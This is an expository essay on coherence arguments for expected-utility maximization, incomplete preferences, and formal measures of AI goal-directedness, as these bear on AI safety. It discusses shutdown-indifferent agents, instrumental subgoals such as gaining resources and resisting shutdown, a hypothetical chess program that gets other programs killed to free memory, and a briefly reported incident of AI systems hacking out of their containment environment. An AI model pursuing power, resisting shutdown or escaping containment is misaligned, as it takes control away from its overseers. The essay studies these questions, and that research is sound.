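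Refusing is undominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But refusing can't maximize expected utility. Let a be the utility lost by getting −1 instead of 0, and b the utility gained by getting +1 instead of 0. Naming a number that has probability p of being the hidden one beats refusing by (1 − p)b − pa, which is positive whenever p is less than b/(a + b). There are infinitely many whole numbers, so some must have a probability that small.

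The example depends on that infinity. With only a thousand numbers, all equally likely, refusing does maximize expected utility for a player to whom losing matters more than 999 times as much as winning. The essay doesn't settle whether the claim holds for games with a fixed limit on their length. A commenter complained that refusing such a good bet means passing up free money, which suggests that avoiding dominated strategies may be too weak a standard for capable agents.

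### Would an agent close its own gaps?

Thornley is interested in gaps partly because he hopes to build AI that has no preference between being shut down and carrying on, and so won't give up anything to resist shutdown. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such gaps would be unstable because an agent could do better by filling them in.

Their example is two people sharing a pizza, each with a veto over any swap. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. John's are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

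Before the offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Each gains 1 unit of utility when pepperoni replaces mushroom, so a shift of 10 percentage points is worth 0.1 to each on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, until it becomes a utility maximizer.

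They acknowledge that in this model David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley builds on this mismatch, replying that an agent that looks ahead can use the Caprice Rule and doesn't need a contract. If the agent doesn't look ahead, it won't notice what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent might look ahead on the agent's behalf. This case matters most for trained networks, because training could favour weights that behave as if the gaps were filled, even if the network doesn't look ahead itself. Thornley grants that gradient descent might make complete preferences hard to avoid, but the effect depends on which trades occur. Suppose half the time choosing B over A leads to a later offer of A+, and half the time choosing A over B leads to a later offer of B+,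 an improved B. A short-sighted agent that picks A with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). That is always 0.5, so committing the agent to A or B doesn't help. If the first case occurs 60% of the time, always choosing B lowers the probability to 0.4.

Wentworth also objected that even a far-sighted agent may not know which trades it will be offered. Suppose there is a 50% chance that taking B leads to an offer of A+, which the graduate would accept. Taking B then gives her an even gamble between A+ and B, with average scores of 5 for love and 5.5 for money. The gamble's weighted totals are 5.3 and 5.2, compared with 6 and 4 for A. She still has no preference between A and the gamble, so on Thornley's account she can keep A without following a dominated strategy.

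Another commenter disagreed, because taking B never leads to anything she finds worse than A and sometimes leads to something better. Thornley answered that a principle requiring her to take B would produce cyclic preferences if applied generally. Philosophers still debate how dominance should work for gambles when preferences are incomplete, for example in Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025).

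Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally supports Thornley's position, proving that gaps in an agent's preferences need not force it into strictly dominated strategies. Petersen says in later comments that the results hold for decision problems of any size. They also cover agents with false beliefs about what lies ahead. Such an agent can still make mistakes, but its beliefs cause them, and an agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same situations.

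A rule like Thornley's might still gradually remove the preference gaps it protects. Each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices, so its behaviour may come to resemble that of an agent with complete preferences, an effect known as trammelling. Petersen argues that trammelling is limited when agents don't foresee all their options. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens at the start. If so, the agent would avoid losses but might lose the feature that made it willing to shut down.

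### A money pump for completeness

Gustafsson has an argument for completeness that doesn't rely on the agent happening to make a bad choice. Applied to the graduate, it runs as follows. She holds A, and a recruiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay £1 and keep A.
2. Pay £2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for a slightly worse version of B.

Refusing all four offers leaves her with A for free. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between A and the worse version of B, so she might accept. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving her with the worse version of B and can't lead to anything she prefers to B, so if she is cautious, she accepts B. At the second offer, she has no preference between paying £2 to keep A and getting B, so she might pay. Refusing the first then risks a larger payment and can't lead to anything she prefers, so she pays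 £1 to keep the job she already had.

This depends on a premise Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley's rule violates the premise because options the agent has already refused also count. Under his rule, a graduate who has refused to pay £1 won't later pay £2, and if she has refused B she won't take a worse version of it, so she can safely refuse the first offer.

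Gustafsson recognises that a binding rule for breaking ties would block his argument, but he thinks an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost and should not affect the present choice. He also argues against sticking to a plan you would now prefer to abandon. This second objection is strongest when preferences are cyclic. The pizza agent could avoid paying by resolving to keep its onion pizza, but at the last offer it would have to turn down mushroom, which it prefers. The graduate's plan settles only choices where she has no preference, so it never requires her to turn down an option she prefers.

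Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational, and for that it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. But a prediction about whether an AI system will complete its preferences depends on that likelihood. If the system rarely faces trades that exploit the gaps in its preferences, or follows a rule that makes those trades harmless, losses won't put much pressure on it to fill them.

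### What survives

The argument against cyclic preferences is the strongest. An agent with such preferences can lose money even when it foresees the whole scheme, and it can avoid the loss only by choosing against its own preferences at some point. For an agent with complete and transitive preferences, the complete class theorem also links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, at least for the decisions it covers.

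Without completeness, the result is weaker. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. The remaining axioms yield a set of expected utilities instead of a single one, much like the graduate's range of weights. An AI with preferences like this could be highly capable and still have no single utility function that predicts what it will do when the expected utilities in the set rank its options differently.

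All of these results apply only to agents that have preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the arguments don't apply to a system without preferences that its own choices could thwart. So to apply them to the red-door agent, we must first decide what its preferences are about. If they can be about entire histories, any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

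## Does maximizing expected utility amount to having goals?

For any policy, it is simple to construct a utility function that the policy maximizes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) to argue that a system can maximize expected utility without having goals in any ordinary sense. He relies on an intuitive idea of goal-directed behaviour, as behaviour that looks aimed at achieving something, and gives no formal definition.

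### A utility function for any policy

Take any policy that always picks the same action after the same history. Give a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have picked at that point, and 0 otherwise:

U(h) = 1 if aₜ = π(hₜ) at every step t, and 0 otherwise

Here π is the policy, aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is everything the agent has observed and done before that action. An agent that follows π produces a history with utility 1 in any environment, so its expected utility is 1, the maximum possible. Any policy with some chance of departing from π has an expected utility below 1.

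Shah himself gives the agent one point for each step on which it does what π would do. As a commenter pointed out, π may not be optimal under this scoring if runs can end. Suppose π takes the red-door agent to a door in three moves, ending the run with 3 points. An agent that makes the first two moves, steps back once and then follows π to the door earns 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 points, so π is not optimal. Shah replied that he had assumed runs never end, in which case either version works.

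The recipe works for the red-door agent whether it walks to doors, walks to red objects or bumps into walls. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. All of them maximize expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit them, since it is hard to say what they would count as a loss. But none of them seems to be trying to achieve anything.

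A robot that tried to twitch as often as possible might be dangerous, because it could gather spare parts and resist being switched off. Shah's robot is only a random number generator connected to motors. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and the recipe gives a utility of 1 to the history in which it breaks down at exactly that moment.

Shah doesn't think intelligence rules out such agents. One could have an excellent model of the world that didn't affect its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about AI developers and doesn't follow from any theorem about utility.

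The recipe seems to leave the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with no content. Shah's explanation is that most of the axioms concern lotteries, and someone who watches a policy in a predictable world never sees it choose between lotteries. In a later comment, he described the theorem as a way of compressing a description of an agent's choices. With 10 possible outcomes, an agent has 45 pairs to choose between, and infinitely many once the options include lotteries. If the agent satisfies the axioms, 10 numbers summarize all of its choices. But the axioms allow any 10 numbers, and the description gets no shorter if the outcomes are entire histories and the numbers only record what the policy does.

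A researcher who had used the same construction in an earlier paper agreed with Shah's conclusion but thought that physical limits might restore some of the original argument. An arbitrary policy would need an enormous table, because with four possible moves there are more than 10⁸⁰ sequences of 133 moves, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any policy that a real machine follows over long periods must therefore have some structure that makes it compact. Shah accepted the broader point, but a compact policy need not have a goal, since a robot that just twitches takes very little code.

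### States, actions and histories

Suppose an agent moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, forever. As with the circular pizza preferences, no utility function over states favours every move, because A would need a higher utility than itself. Adding up the utilities of the states the agent visits doesn't make circling the better choice either. If the agent can go straight to the best of the three states and stay there, it will do at least as well as by circling, and better if each move costs a penny.

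An agent that keeps paying to cycle through A, B and C in a money pump can still be maximizing a utility function over histories, with every move satisfying its preferences. Shah's construction assigns utility 1 to the history in which the agent keeps circling and 0 to all others. Alternatively, the agent's preferences can depend on the time step, so that it likes B best at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, C best at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on, and A best at the remaining steps.

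It would be a mistake to rule out all preferences that depend on history as cheating. Katja Grace's reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris and then come back. Anyone who cares about keeping a promise, or about how they won a game, also has preferences of this kind.

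Restricting utility functions to states of the world may not exclude odd preferences. If a camera films the twitching robot, the final state of the world includes a record of every twitch, and a utility function over final states can reward that record. Shah therefore doubts that the restriction is enough unless states are described coarsely, using only the sorts of features people care about. Other commenters think considering only a single moment is too narrow. An agent that wants a garden to flower all summer cares about a stretch of time, but it is much more like an ordinary goal-seeker than the twitching robot is.

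Reinforcement learning usually does something in between and assigns rewards to a state together with the action the agent takes in it. This is enough to make the circling agent optimal, with a reward of 1 for going to B when in A, to C when in B and to A when in C. But David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that there are tasks no reward of this kind can express. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left button and a right button. We want it to always press left or always press right, and we don't care which. If both policies are optimal, left and right must be equally good in each room, so pressing left in one room and right in the other is optimal too. A reward that depends on the agent's history can solve this problem if it is given only for runs without a switch.

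So how much we learn from "it maximizes expected utility" depends on what the utility function is allowed to take as input. This also affects arguments about danger, which often rest on the claim that agents with very different goals will share some subgoals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proved versions of this claim for randomly chosen rewards. For most such rewards, a sufficiently far-sighted optimal agent tends to go where more final states remain available to it.

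For example, suppose an agent moves left or right, then makes a second move. Going left puts it in a sealed room, where the second move changes nothing. Going right lets it use the second move to choose among three other rooms. If the four rooms' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times out of four, so most agents that maximize value go right and keep their options open.

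If we assign the random values to histories instead, the best history starts with right only half the time, because three histories start with left and three with right. Maximizing utility then no longer favours keeping options open. So before we expect an expected-utility maximizer to gather resources, we need some reason to think that its utility depends on where it ends up and not on the exact sequence of its moves. Shah makes a similar point about small errors in a utility function. If the function gives 1 instead of 0 to one history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, the error is small and so are its consequences.

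Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult even if we know the entire policy. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Suppose the red-door agent walks to a red key. It might value red things and plan well, hate red things and plan as badly as possible, or have no preferences and a planner that ignores rewards and heads for red. All of these pairs produce the same behaviour, so further observation can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any.

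People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, by assuming a lot about how people plan and what they are likely to want. Anyone who infers an AI system's goals from its behaviour has to make similar assumptions, with less experience to support them.

### When a utility function is the best description

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed an important connection. In his view, a system is goal-directed if modeling it as maximizing expected utility is the best way to predict it, not just a possible way to model it.

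He imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is enough. Another program could model the whole world, consider the consequences of every possible twitch and select the actual ones because a utility function ranks their consequences highest, but it would be much longer and predict no better. Modelling a chess program as trying to win, however, makes it much easier to predict. Someone who doesn't know how it works can often predict its moves by thinking about what they would do to win.

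This resembles Yudkowsky's requirement that an assumed preference shorten the description of what happens. It rules out the utility functions produced by Shah's recipe, which can't predict anything until someone has listed the policy's actions.

Shah replied that he had suggested something similar himself, but that the idea proves too much as an argument about risk. The best model for a given person depends partly on what that person knows. Many of Shah's relatives treat their laptops as though they were pursuing goals, and that may be the best model available to someone who knows nothing about computers, but it doesn't follow that the laptops will try to take over the world.

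A shortest-program test does not depend on personal knowledge, although its result still varies by a fixed amount with the choice of programming language. The test is also hard to apply. Another commenter pointed out that checking whether a utility maximizer is the best model of an AI system could involve working out a great deal of the system's behaviour, and anyone who had done that could probably check directly whether it would deceive people.

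Fernandez's proposal makes "utility maximizer" a substantive description again, because it applies only to systems that are easier to predict when described that way. A proof that *some* utility function fits a system's behavior doesn't show that a short one does.

### If an agent already has goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thought Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never meant to make. She read Yudkowsky as saying that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. That claim doesn't tell us which systems are goal-directed.

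Shah largely agreed that a conditional argument of this kind works. He was concerned that readers drew the stronger conclusion that any sufficiently intelligent system must have goals, whether or not anyone intended it. A talk he cites does assume that programmers give the AI something to care about, but he thinks the assumption is easy to miss.

Kosoy acknowledged that, on her version, knowing that goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without limits on the utility function. She took this as a reason to look for better assumptions than those of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. She also thought people would need powerful goal-directed systems to defend themselves against dangerous ones, so she didn't favor avoiding goals altogether.

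Shah and Kosoy disagreed about whether a system that can plan will also have goals. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes for people without trying to gain resources for itself. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a model of the world that its designers supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own detailed model, which would include the fact that gaining resources is useful. This is a good reason to think that the system's model would include that fact, but whether the system acts on it depends on how it chooses its actions.

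Chess programs are a useful test because they plan extremely well. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes an agent that considers only legal chess moves. It will never try to hack its way out of the game or insult its opponent, though either might help it win. Current chess programs work this way, and they play far better than any human.

Restricting the available moves may not prevent every unwanted side effect. A commenter under Shah's essay imagined a chess program, trained to win, that learns to search very widely early in the game. The search fills the computer's memory, and the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further, so it wins more often, and training reinforces the habit. It would have learned to get rid of competing programs without representing them. The example shows why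 we shouldn't infer from a harmful effect alone that a system has a goal of causing it.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

Shah's recipe fits whatever the agent does, which may suggest that we should also consider what it would have done in other circumstances. A reviewer of his essay argued that it is harder to explain away any behaviour by appealing to preferences over histories once we specify what the system would do in every circumstance. The reviewer added that we can often specify this quite well in practice.

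How much this helps depends on what we count as the same outcome. A policy already specifies an action for every possible history, including those that never occur, so the recipe still works however many histories we test. If testers decide in advance that the only relevant outcome is which object the agent reaches, they can make predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose the red-door agent chooses a red key over a blue door in one maze, and the testers then block its usual route to the key. If its utility depends on reaching the key, it should take another route when one is available, whereas an agent that always turns left will keep turning left.

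Another test uses lotteries. If the agent prefers X to Y, independence requires it to prefer an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z. Testers can detect a violation as long as they treat Z as the same outcome in both gambles. A defender of the agent could answer that "Z after refusing the second gamble" and "Z after refusing the first gamble" are different outcomes. Philosophers call this fine individuation, and it can make any apparently inconsistent set of choices consistent. When the agent is a person, testers can at least ask whether they cared about the difference.

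The reviewer's main complaint was that Shah's essay had led people to underestimate how often coherence theorems apply to real systems. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited food and energy. If we assume that an efficient bacterium doesn't waste them, we can use the theorems to predict something about how it would behave. The prediction could be wrong, which is a sign that it has content.

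Shah agreed that when we study a particular system, we can usually see what its resources are and what it might use them for. He objected to an abstract argument that assumes only that an AI system is intelligent, because that assumption provides no information about the system's counterfactual behaviour.

### Pressure from conflicting preferences

Grace challenges Shah's conclusion in a different way. She accepts that no behaviour is logically inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. But she thinks coherence arguments could still give us reason to expect some kinds of behaviour more than others, and that this matters more than logical consistency for predicting what advanced AI will do.

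Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. An observer can find a utility function that the twitches maximize. But suppose the twitching results from a conflict between Alex's preferences. If Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it has a reason to do so, even though its behaviour already maximizes a utility function.

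Grace gives a more realistic example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It first offers $5 a week, then agrees to $7 for a membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership. The assistant might have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

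She uses two parked cars to explain why the internal difference matters. In one, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other, a couple can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace describes three ways pressure towards coherence could act on AI systems: an agent might correct itself, the people or selection processes that produce it might favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents might do better in competition. She concentrates on self-correction and expects the other two to be similar, though she hasn't worked them out in detail.

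She then guesses that the pressure usually leads towards recognisable goals. Suppose an agent is willing to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades, or for something unrelated to the balls. Wasting less will also make it better at getting whatever it values. An agent that starts out caring about fairly normal things, such as money or clicks, is therefore unlikely to end up like Shah's twitching robot.

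Grace doesn't claim that this makes advanced AI certain to have goals. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans have remained inconsistent in some choices for hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it, though its makers might still have reasons to change it if its behaviour wasted their money.

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, objected in a comment on Grace's essay that she hadn't explained what an internal preference is. Grace suggests in a footnote that it might be something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But that defines preferences by behaviour again, which she was trying to avoid. Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't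 follow that people have health points inside them.

Another commenter replied that a points system could be very useful if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolism. Similarly, a utility function might usefully summarize an agent's choices without helping anyone understand how the agent makes them.

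Ngo's objection shows that Grace's argument is incomplete, but I think her cars survive it in a limited form.

The two couples have different wishes whether or not anyone can define a wish precisely. Researchers may likewise find separate parts of a network that push it in different directions, as the mouse network seemed to head for both the cheese and the corner. But if a network has fixed weights and can't detect such a conflict, any pressure to resolve it would have to come from further training.

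Shah answered that Grace had started with an agent that cares about things. He thought her argument worked if we also expect those things to be fairly simple, but then we have assumed goal-directedness from the start. He wasn't sure that the assumption held for every capable system, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

The two of them mostly agreed once they separated weak goals from strong ones. A system that has some tendency to favour certain outcomes may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. A system with no such tendency probably faces no such pressure, and neither of them claimed to know how strong it is in other systems. AI Impacts likewise treats coherence as compatible with any behaviour, and asks separately what coherent agents will tend to be like. Another participant suggested that Shah replace "imply" with "entail"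 in his title, because people often use "imply" to mean "make more likely", and the essay now has that title.

### What training on outcomes could add

The argument resumed in 2026, when a commenter on Shah's essay objected that Shah had missed how the original argument was supposed to work in practice. Suppose an AI system keeps trading in a circle between apples, bananas and cherries, and pays a penny for each trade. Almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will score this strategy poorly. One could describe the system as having an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference. The commenter argued that this is also why most animals behave as if they can rank the things they want.

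As evidence, the commenter cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI systems hacked out of the environment meant to contain them. The commenter argued that systems with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

The incident is evidence that some trained systems can work towards an outcome over many steps, but it is weaker evidence about why they do so. Comparing these agents with similar ones trained in another way would help show whether outcome-based training is responsible.

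A reply divided the argument into two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent. The second is that if so, and if the agent is highly competent, it will adopt dangerous subgoals such as gaining power. The second part doesn't establish the first. An agent might want only to act at random without planning ahead, and it could satisfy that desire perfectly without gaining power over anything.

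The person who replied thought there were good arguments for the first part, including the argument about training. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, determines the reward. This person therefore strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out the alternatives, so researchers can still try to build systems that also care about other things.

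One critic accepted the essay's narrower point but called its title false and said it had misled many people. The critic argued that current training rewards systems for results, and that this is enough to make the argument work. A defender of the title answered that coherence arguments usually assume an agent that does well by *its own* preferences. If those preferences aren't about future outcomes, the agent can satisfy them perfectly without pursuing any. Defining "coherent" as good at bringing about future outcomes would make the conclusion that coherent agents pursue outcomes partly circular.

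Training clearly discourages some preferences over histories. Suppose the red-door agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching a door, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9. If the agent reaches the door after five steps, it gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it first walks in a three-step circle, it arrives after eight steps and gets 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so gradient descent will tend to make the circle less probable.

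Other preferences don't lower an agent's return in training. If two routes to the door are equally short, an agent that always takes the left one gets the same return as one that has no preference. Circling in situations that never come up in training doesn't lower the return either. Training could also remove wasteful behaviour by producing efficient rules of thumb, without producing anything inside the network that compares outcomes. So the fact that the training process grades outcomes isn't enough to show that the trained network compares them.

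To complete the argument, we would need the premise that rewarding a network for outcomes tends to produce one that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes, and that continues to do so outside its training distribution. The outcomes needn't be the ones its developers intended. But dangerous subgoals would follow only if the network could bring about those outcomes more fully or more reliably with extra resources or time.

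## Measuring goal-directedness and consistent preferences

Every policy maximizes some utility function, so calling a trained network a utility maximizer is informative only if the definition excludes some systems. Researchers have proposed several such definitions since 2018. More recently, they have measured how fully language models pursue the goals in their instructions and how consistent the models' preferences are. Much of this work starts from an idea by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

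### The intentional stance

Dennett describes different strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what those make reasonable. In his view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever its inner workings.

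Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is much simpler to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

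So a network can be a good candidate for the intentional stance without running a search. But how useful the stance is depends on who is predicting, which was Shah's objection about his relatives and their laptops. The formal definitions are meant to replace personal judgements of usefulness with a calculation or an experiment.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal. An observer can describe any system either way, so they compare how well the two descriptions predict its behaviour. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

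P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) ÷ [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covers four goals, one for each balloon, and predicts that the triangle will usually take one of the best moves towards its goal. The device hypothesis covers rules that choose a move from the kind of square ahead and the previous move. Six kinds of square and four previous moves make 24 situations. A rule chooses one of four moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or about 300 trillion, before allowing for random errors.

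The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves and calculated its probability under each hypothesis. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better, and each extra point means the path was about 2.7 times less probable.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
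| Reaching the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds favour a device by more than 200 million to one for the circles, and an agent by more than 900 to one for the direct path to the magenta balloon. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favour an agent by almost 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule predicts the path badly. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it isn't very good at reaching its goal.

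The random path shows a weakness of the method, which picks the better of two hypotheses without testing whether either is good. It gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but neither hypothesis fits well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than both.

The result also depends on which goals the observer includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent hypothesis scored 92.14 and the device hypothesis 64.49, where lower is better, so the verdict was device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.30, and the verdict for the same moves became agent.

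### If its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that observing what a system actually does isn't enough to tell whether it is goal-directed. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper also points out that when a system makes only a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal to it couldn't make the description shorter.

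*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left.

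If the experimenters make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips the opposite way three times out of four, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7. A mouse that moves in order to get cheese should switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice. If it still chooses right after that, it was not choosing right to get the cheese.

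By this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about reinforcement learning. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is part of an agent. The trained policy in general is not an agent, because its weights no longer change.

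The red-door agent would probably fail the test. If engineers reversed its controls, so that the command for left moved it right, a frozen policy without memory would keep giving the same command for the same picture. This would hold even if the network ran an internal search, as long as the search relied on a fixed assumption about what each command does. So a network can be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense without being an agent by this test. A language model may do better, despite its frozen weights, because someone can tell it in the prompt that the controls are reversed.

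The test also has practical uses. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past data on real users. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the policy that training produces. The system would therefore adapt to how its recommendations influence people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

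The answer still depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the thing an agent ultimately cares about, their method treats the nearest earlier step towards it as the goal. The method also mistakenly counts a human and a robot that share a utility function as a single agent.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and give it a scale. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which the best prediction based on a goal beats random guessing. For a policy π and a utility function U,

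MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[Σ (ln p_β(a | s) − ln(1/n))]

The sum covers the agent's decisions. At each one, a is the action it takes, s is what it observes, and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over what the agent actually does, and p_β(a | s) is the probability the goal-based prediction gives that action.

For a single decision, p_β(a | s) is proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. A similar formula for longer tasks accounts for later decisions. The number β sets how reliably the imagined agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. The formula gives the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, so the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

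Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a red object and a blue one and picks the red one 90% of the time. Give red a utility of 1 and blue a utility of 0. The predicted probability of red is then e^β/(e^β + 1), and the best prediction sets it to 0.9, which means β = ln 9, or about 2.2. The calculation for each choice is:

- goal-based prediction: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33
- coin flip: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69
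- difference: about 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and 0.37 nats is about 0.53 bits. A more confident prediction would do worse. A probability of 0.99 for red would beat the coin flip by only 0.22 nats, because the penalty is large for the one choice in ten that it gets wrong. An agent that picks red 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always picks red scores 0.69, and one that picks at random scores 0.

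The measure gives the same result if we double every utility or add a constant to all of them, since β adjusts to compensate. It is always zero for a goal that the agent's actions can't affect. An agent that picks the blue object 90% of the time also scores 0.37 for the goal of getting red, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues are measuring how unlikely it is that the agent's performance on a goal is an accident, so consistently avoiding something counts as much as consistently getting it.

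If nobody knows what the goal might be, researchers can search through a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If those functions can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's recipe works. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers make utility depend only on other things, such as where the agent ends up. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

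The opposite mistake is to leave out what the agent is pursuing. If it chooses objects by shape and the researchers record only colour, it may score near zero despite a strong preference. A low score therefore means that the recorded variables provide little evidence of a goal. Scores also add up over decisions, so comparing raw scores between a short task and a long one can mislead. Ten separate choices like the one above would give 3.7 nats.

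In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues placed agents in a small grid with a cliff and a goal region, and gradually enlarged the region. Each agent acted optimally, but its goal-directedness score for the stated goal fell as the task became easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for it. The score stayed high when they also searched for other utility functions. The agents were heading for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal predicted their behavior better than the stated goal did.

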